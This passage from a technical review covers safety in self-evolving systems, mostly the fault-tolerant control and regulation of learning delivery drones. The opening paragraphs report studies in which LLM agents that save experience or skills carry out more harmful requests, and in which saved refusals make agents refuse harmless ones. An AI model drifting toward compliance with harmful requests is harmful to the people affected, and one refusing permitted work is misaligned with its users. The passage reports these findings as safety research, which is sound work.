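*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest support for the original finding. The agents saved experience only from harmless tasks, yet all seven models then carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of harmful requests carried out by a simulated household agent rose from 24.5 to 36.4 per cent. The extra text in the prompt did not cause the increase. On a set of web tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37 to 51 per cent with saved experience, but only to 38 per cent with the same amount of additional instructions.

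The agents learned from the saved experience how to complete tasks, but not when to refuse them. But some of the increase reflects greater competence rather than weaker caution. In 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases that turned unsafe, depending on the model, the memories mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, so it could complete harmful tasks it had previously failed at.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. Saving skills made the agents more useful in 15 combinations and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, and every agent used the same language model, so the results may not apply to agents with ordinary users or other models.

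The remedies so far are partial. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate recovered only from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that saving examples of refusals reduced harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proposes restricting changes in a small part of the model that is critical for safety and letting the rest evolve freely.

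Mao and colleagues instead check each skill both when the agent saves it and when it retrieves it. On one agent, this reduced the rate of harm in later benign tasks from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. The agent also completed fewer of those tasks, because removing an unsafe step sometimes removed a useful one. A second version reduced harm to 5.3 per cent and kept task completion within 1.3 percentage points of the unprotected agent's.

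## Coordinating the three properties and approving them for use

Most of the conflicts described so far arise because several loops act on one machine without coordination. Engineers can rank the loops, run them at different speeds, limit what the optimiser may use up, and test each change before keeping it. Each measure addresses some of the conflicts but reduces performance somewhat.

### Priorities and a mode manager

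A mode manager is a small program, usually with fixed rules, that determines which loops may act at any time. A sensible order is safety limits first, then recovery from faults, then adaptation, and optimisation last. Wirsing and Belzner (2023), in *Towards Systematically Engineering Autonomous Systems using Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, similarly separate safety goals, which are hard requirements, from optimisation goals, which need only be met as far as possible. Because the surroundings are uncertain, they write a safety goal as a probability, such as a 99 per cent chance of avoiding obstacles, with a level of confidence in that figure.

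A simple manager has three modes. In normal mode, all the loops run. An alarm switches the drone to suspect mode, which suspends tuning and weight updates until there is a diagnosis. A confirmed fault switches it to degraded mode, where recovery and adaptation continue but tuning stays off.

Suspending tuning after an alarm stops the optimiser from experimenting with capacity that recovery needs and from learning from data that the fault has distorted. It cannot restore capacity that the optimiser used up before the fault. The main drawback is lost tuning time. With the alarm threshold of 10 from the earlier example, false alarms occur on average at most about once every seven minutes. If each one suspends tuning for a minute, the drone loses up to 12 per cent of its tuning time.

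The evidence for mode managers comes more from practice than from controlled comparisons. Spacecraft have long switched to a safe mode after serious faults. Horeis and Rinaldo describe a version of this routine for cars that also reorganises the system after a failure. In the X-15 accident, the adaptive system was still on when it began to oscillate, and a mode manager might have switched it off earlier.

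### Separate speeds for the loops

Two loops that correct the same error can make each other oscillate, as in the earlier example of the drone's height. Letting the fast loop settle before the slow one acts prevents this. If adaptation removes 20 per cent of the remaining error at each step, 11 per cent is left after 10 steps and about 1 per cent after 20, so a tuner that acts every 20 steps measures the settled result. At 50 steps per second, 500 tuning trials then take 200 seconds, compared with 10 seconds if the tuner acted at every step.

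Control theory supports this approach. Engineers describe a system with fast and slow parts using a small number ε, roughly the ratio of the fast part's response time to the slow part's. The simulation in *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems* (2026) uses an ε of 0.02, so the fast part responds about 50 times as quickly as the slow part. Stability proofs for such systems usually require ε to be small enough, and a fault can increase it. If a weak motor halves the share of the error corrected at each step, from 20 to 10 per cent, 12 per cent of the error remains after 20 steps, and the tuner starts to react before the corrections are finished.

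Separate speeds do not prevent masking, so the detector still has to monitor the commands.

### Safety margins as constraints

To stop an optimiser from using up spare capacity, engineers can make that capacity a condition of the problem:

maximise J(π) subject to M(π) ≥ M_min

Here, M is the safety margin and M_min is the smallest margin allowed. The six-rotor drone from the earlier example can lift 40 N if one rotor fails and the opposite one has to stop. Reserving a tenth of that lift for gusts limits the drone's total weight to 36 N. Without this limit, the optimiser would set the weight at 54 N, so the drone carries 18 N less cargo on every flight to survive a failure that may never happen.

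Wirsing and Belzner describe methods that enforce constraints by combining the reward and a penalty for violations into a single objective, with a coefficient that training adjusts. Such methods usually limit violations only on average, as in the three-tank experiment, so individual violations remain possible. A limit on take-off weight is easier to enforce because the operator can check it before the flight. Both kinds of constraint protect only the margins that engineers have listed.

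### Testing a change before it becomes permanent

A change gate prevents a new set of weights or settings from becoming permanent until it has passed tests. It addresses harmful updates, forgetting and the loss of safety margins. For the drone, the gate could work as follows:

1. The learning algorithm updates a copy of the policy, while the approved version keeps flying.
2. A simulator tests the copy under current conditions, old conditions and a fixed set of faults, with the same shield and recovery module as the real drone.
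3. The copy runs on board without controlling anything, so that engineers can compare its commands with those of the approved policy.
4. The copy flies a limited number of real flights, with the approved version ready to take over.
5. The controller keeps the copy if it meets the criteria, and otherwise discards it.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of flights stay within the safety limits, the copy must complete 299 independent test flights without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A requirement of 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000 flights. A simulator can run that many overnight, but the reliability of the result depends on how accurately the simulator represents real flights.

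The best evidence for such gates comes from the results for self-optimised programs in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. Those results also show that the tests must change when the rules or the machine change.

### Shields

A change gate checks a policy before it flies, while a shield checks each action just before the drone carries it out. Engineers build a typical shield in four steps:

1. They write the safety rule, for instance that the drone must always have enough charge to reach a landing pad.
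2. They model how each action changes the state.
3. They work backwards from the forbidden states and mark every state from which a violation may be unavoidable.
4. During use, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state and substitutes a permitted one.

Suppose every 100 metres of flight uses one unit of charge, and the drone is 500 metres from its pad with six units left. Flying another 100 metres away would leave it 600 metres from the pad with five units, so the shield makes it turn back. Now suppose a weak motor has raised consumption to 1.25 units per 100 metres. The return flight needs 6.25 units, so the drone cannot reach the pad, although the shield's model still classifies its position as safe.

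### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function applies the same idea to continuous motion. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. They also need a model of the motion, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes by itself and g how the command u affects it. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every safe state, at least one available command satisfies

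∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −αh(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The inequality allows h to fall quickly when h is large, only slowly as the machine approaches the edge of the safe region, and not at all at the edge. If the inequality holds throughout, h(t) stays at or above h(0)e^(−αt), so a machine that starts in the safe region remains there.

A safety filter receives the policy's command, finds the commands that satisfy the inequality, and sends the motors the one closest to the original.

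For example, the drone has to stay at least 2 metres from a wall, so h = d − 2, where d is its distance from the wall in metres. The policy commands a speed u towards the wall, and wind adds another 1 metre per second in the same direction, so dh/dt = −(u + 1). With α = 1, the inequality becomes u ≤ h − 1. At 5 metres from the wall, the filter allows up to 2 metres per second and reduces a command of 3 to 2. At 2 metres, the command has to be at least 1 metre per second away from the wall to cancel the wind.

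### When a fault makes the model wrong

Suppose a fault halves the effect of every command. The true motion is then dh/dt = −(0.5u + 1), but the filter still allows u = h − 1. If the policy keeps steering the drone towards the wall, h settles at −1 and the drone ends up 1 metre from the wall, although every command passed the filter.

Engineers can prepare for this by designing the filter for the worst case. If effectiveness may be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the filter must require u ≤ 2(h − 1) near the wall. The damaged drone then stops at 2 metres, as intended, but a healthy one stops at 2.5 metres. The extra half metre hardly matters in open air, but it could prevent the drone from passing through a narrow gap.

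Adaptive barrier functions make the filter less conservative by learning the unknown quantity during use. If the data show that effectiveness is at least 0.8, the healthy drone can approach to 2.2 metres. However, Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, warns that when engineers design estimation and safety separately, the machine may violate its limits while the estimate is still settling. Kamaldar derives both from a single function that combines the distance to the safety limit, the control error and the estimation error. The method always allows every command that the worst-case version would allow, and may allow more. In simulation, a drone restricted to a vertical plane flew safely through a narrow gate.

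*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) adds a buffer to the safety limit and proves that the buffer shrinks towards an arbitrarily small value. The proof does not require the commands to vary, which is useful because an optimised policy often produces uninformative data. It assumes that the controller can measure the full state.

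*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) presents the method closest to the problem of a weak rotor. Its filter predicts where the machine would go if a safe backup controller took over. Because a wrong model would make this prediction inaccurate, the method estimates the unknown parameters, including those that determine how commands affect the machine, and tightens the safety condition by a proven bound on the estimation error. The proof also accounts for the actuators' limits, which matters because a filter cannot work if it requires more thrust than the motors can produce.

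Learning can increase the margin. In *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems*, an actuator parameter has a true value of 0.75, an initial estimate of 1.0 and known bounds of 0.5 and 1.5. The margin is proportional to the distance from the estimate to the further bound. This distance rises from 0.5 to 0.75 if the estimate reaches the true value. The filter stays safe but becomes more conservative as the estimate improves, because the bounds do not narrow.

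Any guarantee that relies on such bounds fails if a fault takes the parameter outside them. A rotor that stops has an effectiveness of zero, so bounds of 0.5 to 1 would then be wrong. The fault detector must therefore be able to widen the bounds, even though this makes the filter more restrictive during an emergency.

### A rotor weakens while the drone is tuning

The six-rotor drone is carrying its parcel, and together they weigh 36 N. Each rotor produces 6 N of thrust and can produce up to 10 N. To save battery, the tuner is testing a position gain 20 per cent below the approved value, which makes the drone correct its position more gently. One rotor then loses 30 per cent of its thrust, so the same command produces only 4.2 N.

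With the earlier alarm threshold and illustrative times for diagnosis, the incident could unfold as follows:

| Time after the fault | Mode | What each loop does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 s | Normal | The stabilising controller levels the drone. Adaptation raises the weak rotor's command. The tuner continues its trial while the detector accumulates evidence. |
| 0.4 s | Suspect | The alarm sounds. The manager cancels the trial, restores the approved gain, stops weight updates and widens the bounds in the safety filter. |
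| 0.4 to 1.4 s | Suspect | Adaptation continues, and the detector records its corrections. The estimator attributes the loss to one rotor because the loss stays at the same corner when the drone turns. |
| 1.4 s | Degraded | The recovery module limits speed and tilt and chooses the nearest landing pad. |
| Until landing | Degraded | The safety filter has the final say over every command. Adaptation keeps the drone level, and tuning stays off. |

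The manager restores the approved gain before the diagnosis is complete because the gentler setting slows the drone's response just when it needs to react. It should change the gain over a few steps, since a sudden jump could jolt the drone. Adaptation has to continue because the weak rotor needs a command that would normally produce 8.6 N to deliver its 6 N, and switching off this correction would tilt the drone again.

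The drone can still hover, but finishing the delivery would be riskier than before the fault, when the drone could have survived the loss of any one rotor. The weak rotor can now produce at most 7 N. If one of the four rotors outside the weak pair also failed, the drone would have to stop the rotor opposite the failed one and fly on the two remaining pairs. To stay level, it would have to limit the rotor opposite the weak one to 7 N as well, so total thrust would be at most 7 + 7 + 10 + 10 = 34 N, which is less than the drone's weight.

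The tuner must also discard the data from the interrupted trial, because the weak rotor uses more power and the tuner could wrongly attribute the increase to the new gain. The cumulative-sum detector helps because the last time its total was zero is a good estimate of when the fault began.

The conditions for resuming depend on the diagnosis:

- **False alarm.** Tuning may resume in the same flight after the residual has stayed small for a minute.
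- **Motor replaced.** Tuning may resume once the new motor has passed a test on the pad and the approved settings have passed the change gate again.
- **Motor kept in service.** The operator treats the weakness as a permanent condition and lowers the weight limit to 90 per cent of 34 N, or 30.6 N. Tuning may resume within that limit after new tests.

### What a test of a fixed policy covers

A test shows how one particular function behaves under the conditions tested. When an update changes the weights, the policy becomes a different function, and the old results are only indirect evidence about it. A drone that learned after each flight would need 299 new test flights after every delivery to maintain the assurance in the earlier example. Regulators can deal with this in three ways:

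| Arrangement | What may change in use | What the approval depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen weights | The policy's estimate of the hidden conditions | Tests of one policy under many conditions |
| Changes planned in advance | Stated weights or settings, within limits | Tests of those limits and of the update procedure |
| Open-ended learning | Anything the learning algorithm can alter | Confidence in the algorithm and in monitoring during use |

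A policy that adapts from its recent history keeps its weights fixed, so engineers can test it before release, provided the tests include changes during a run. Planned changes are easiest to test when they affect few parameters. Three gains that each vary between two limits have 2³ = 8 combinations of extreme values, which engineers can test along with points in between. They cannot test every such combination for thousands of weights, so a plan for changing weights must either limit the controller's behaviour or require tests of every new version.

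### The EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Providers of such systems that continue to learn must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes such feedback loops as cases in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. By that description, every controller that learns in use has one, since its actions determine which states it visits. The driving policy in *CRRL*, which learned from its own rescues, is one example. It is less clear when a controller's output counts as "biased".

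The other provision, *Article 43*, requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts changes from continued learning if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Open-ended learning may therefore require a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that anyone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider, with new compliance duties, and argues that the extent of these duties needs clarifying.

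The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It left the provisions on continued learning unchanged.

The same regulation also moves machinery, including robots, out of the group of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching safety requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation was already outside that group, and its regulators must take the Act's technical requirements into account. Those requirements include Article 15 but not Article 43, so a drone maker cannot rely on the Act's exemption for planned changes, and aviation law would need its own version.

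The regulation also specifies that AI used only for purposes such as performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. There is a strong argument that a battery tuner does not qualify for this exclusion if it can use up the thrust the drone needs to survive a rotor failure.

Medical devices are subject to both the AI Act and medical-device law. Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, considers it unclear how the two sets of assessment rules apply to devices that keep learning.

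### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system for planned changes. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a medical device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes, including whether software or people will make them and whether they will affect all devices or only some. The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and acceptance criteria. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

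A similar plan for the drone could allow the position gain to vary by 20 per cent either way, require 299 successful simulated flights for each new value, and prohibit changes while a fault alarm is active. The FDA permits automatic updates but expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, so a plan to "improve flight performance through experience" would not meet that standard.

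### The European aviation regulator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a more restrictive approach. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from 2024, covers models frozen at the time of approval. It excludes learning in operation and all reinforcement learning. The manufacturer of an application outside this scope has no agreed way to show that it is safe, though the application is not necessarily illegal.

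In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's requirements. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Its rulemaking document lists makers of unmanned aircraft among those affected, so these rules could eventually determine whether a delivery drone may keep learning.

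### The case for and against learning in use

The main argument for permitting learning is that conditions keep changing after the weights are frozen. Motors wear, batteries age and new buildings change the wind, so the tests of a frozen policy also become less relevant over time. Machines of the same model differ too, and a single set of weights cannot suit all of them perfectly. Ten minutes of training on the real Go2 more than doubled its speed in shoes, which suggests that forbidding such updates can prevent significant improvements.

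The argument against updates is that they can cause harm that short tests miss, as with the customer-service agent whose safety collapsed after 50 steady rounds. If 1,000 drones each learn separately, they end up with 1,000 different controllers, and investigators need the exact weights from the moment of a crash to reconstruct it. Attackers may also be able to corrupt the data the drones learn from. Horeis and Rinaldo warn that self-managing designs can introduce new kinds of failure and attract attacks, and that few methods exist for verifying them. Emami and colleagues report that NASA started a project in 2009 to develop simpler adaptive controllers and validate them thoroughly, in response to unpredictable behaviour in its neural-network flights.

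Much of the disagreement depends on which improvements cannot wait for a tested release. A policy with frozen weights can respond to changes within seconds by inferring the hidden conditions. For slow changes that affect a whole fleet, engineers can retrain the policy on the ground and release a new version every month. That leaves changes that are specific to one machine and last for hours or weeks, such as a slightly bent arm or an unusual motor. A few adjustable settings with tested limits can handle many of these and fit within a plan approved in advance. For a drone that flies over people, open-ended learning would need to offer a large benefit beyond this to justify the added risk.
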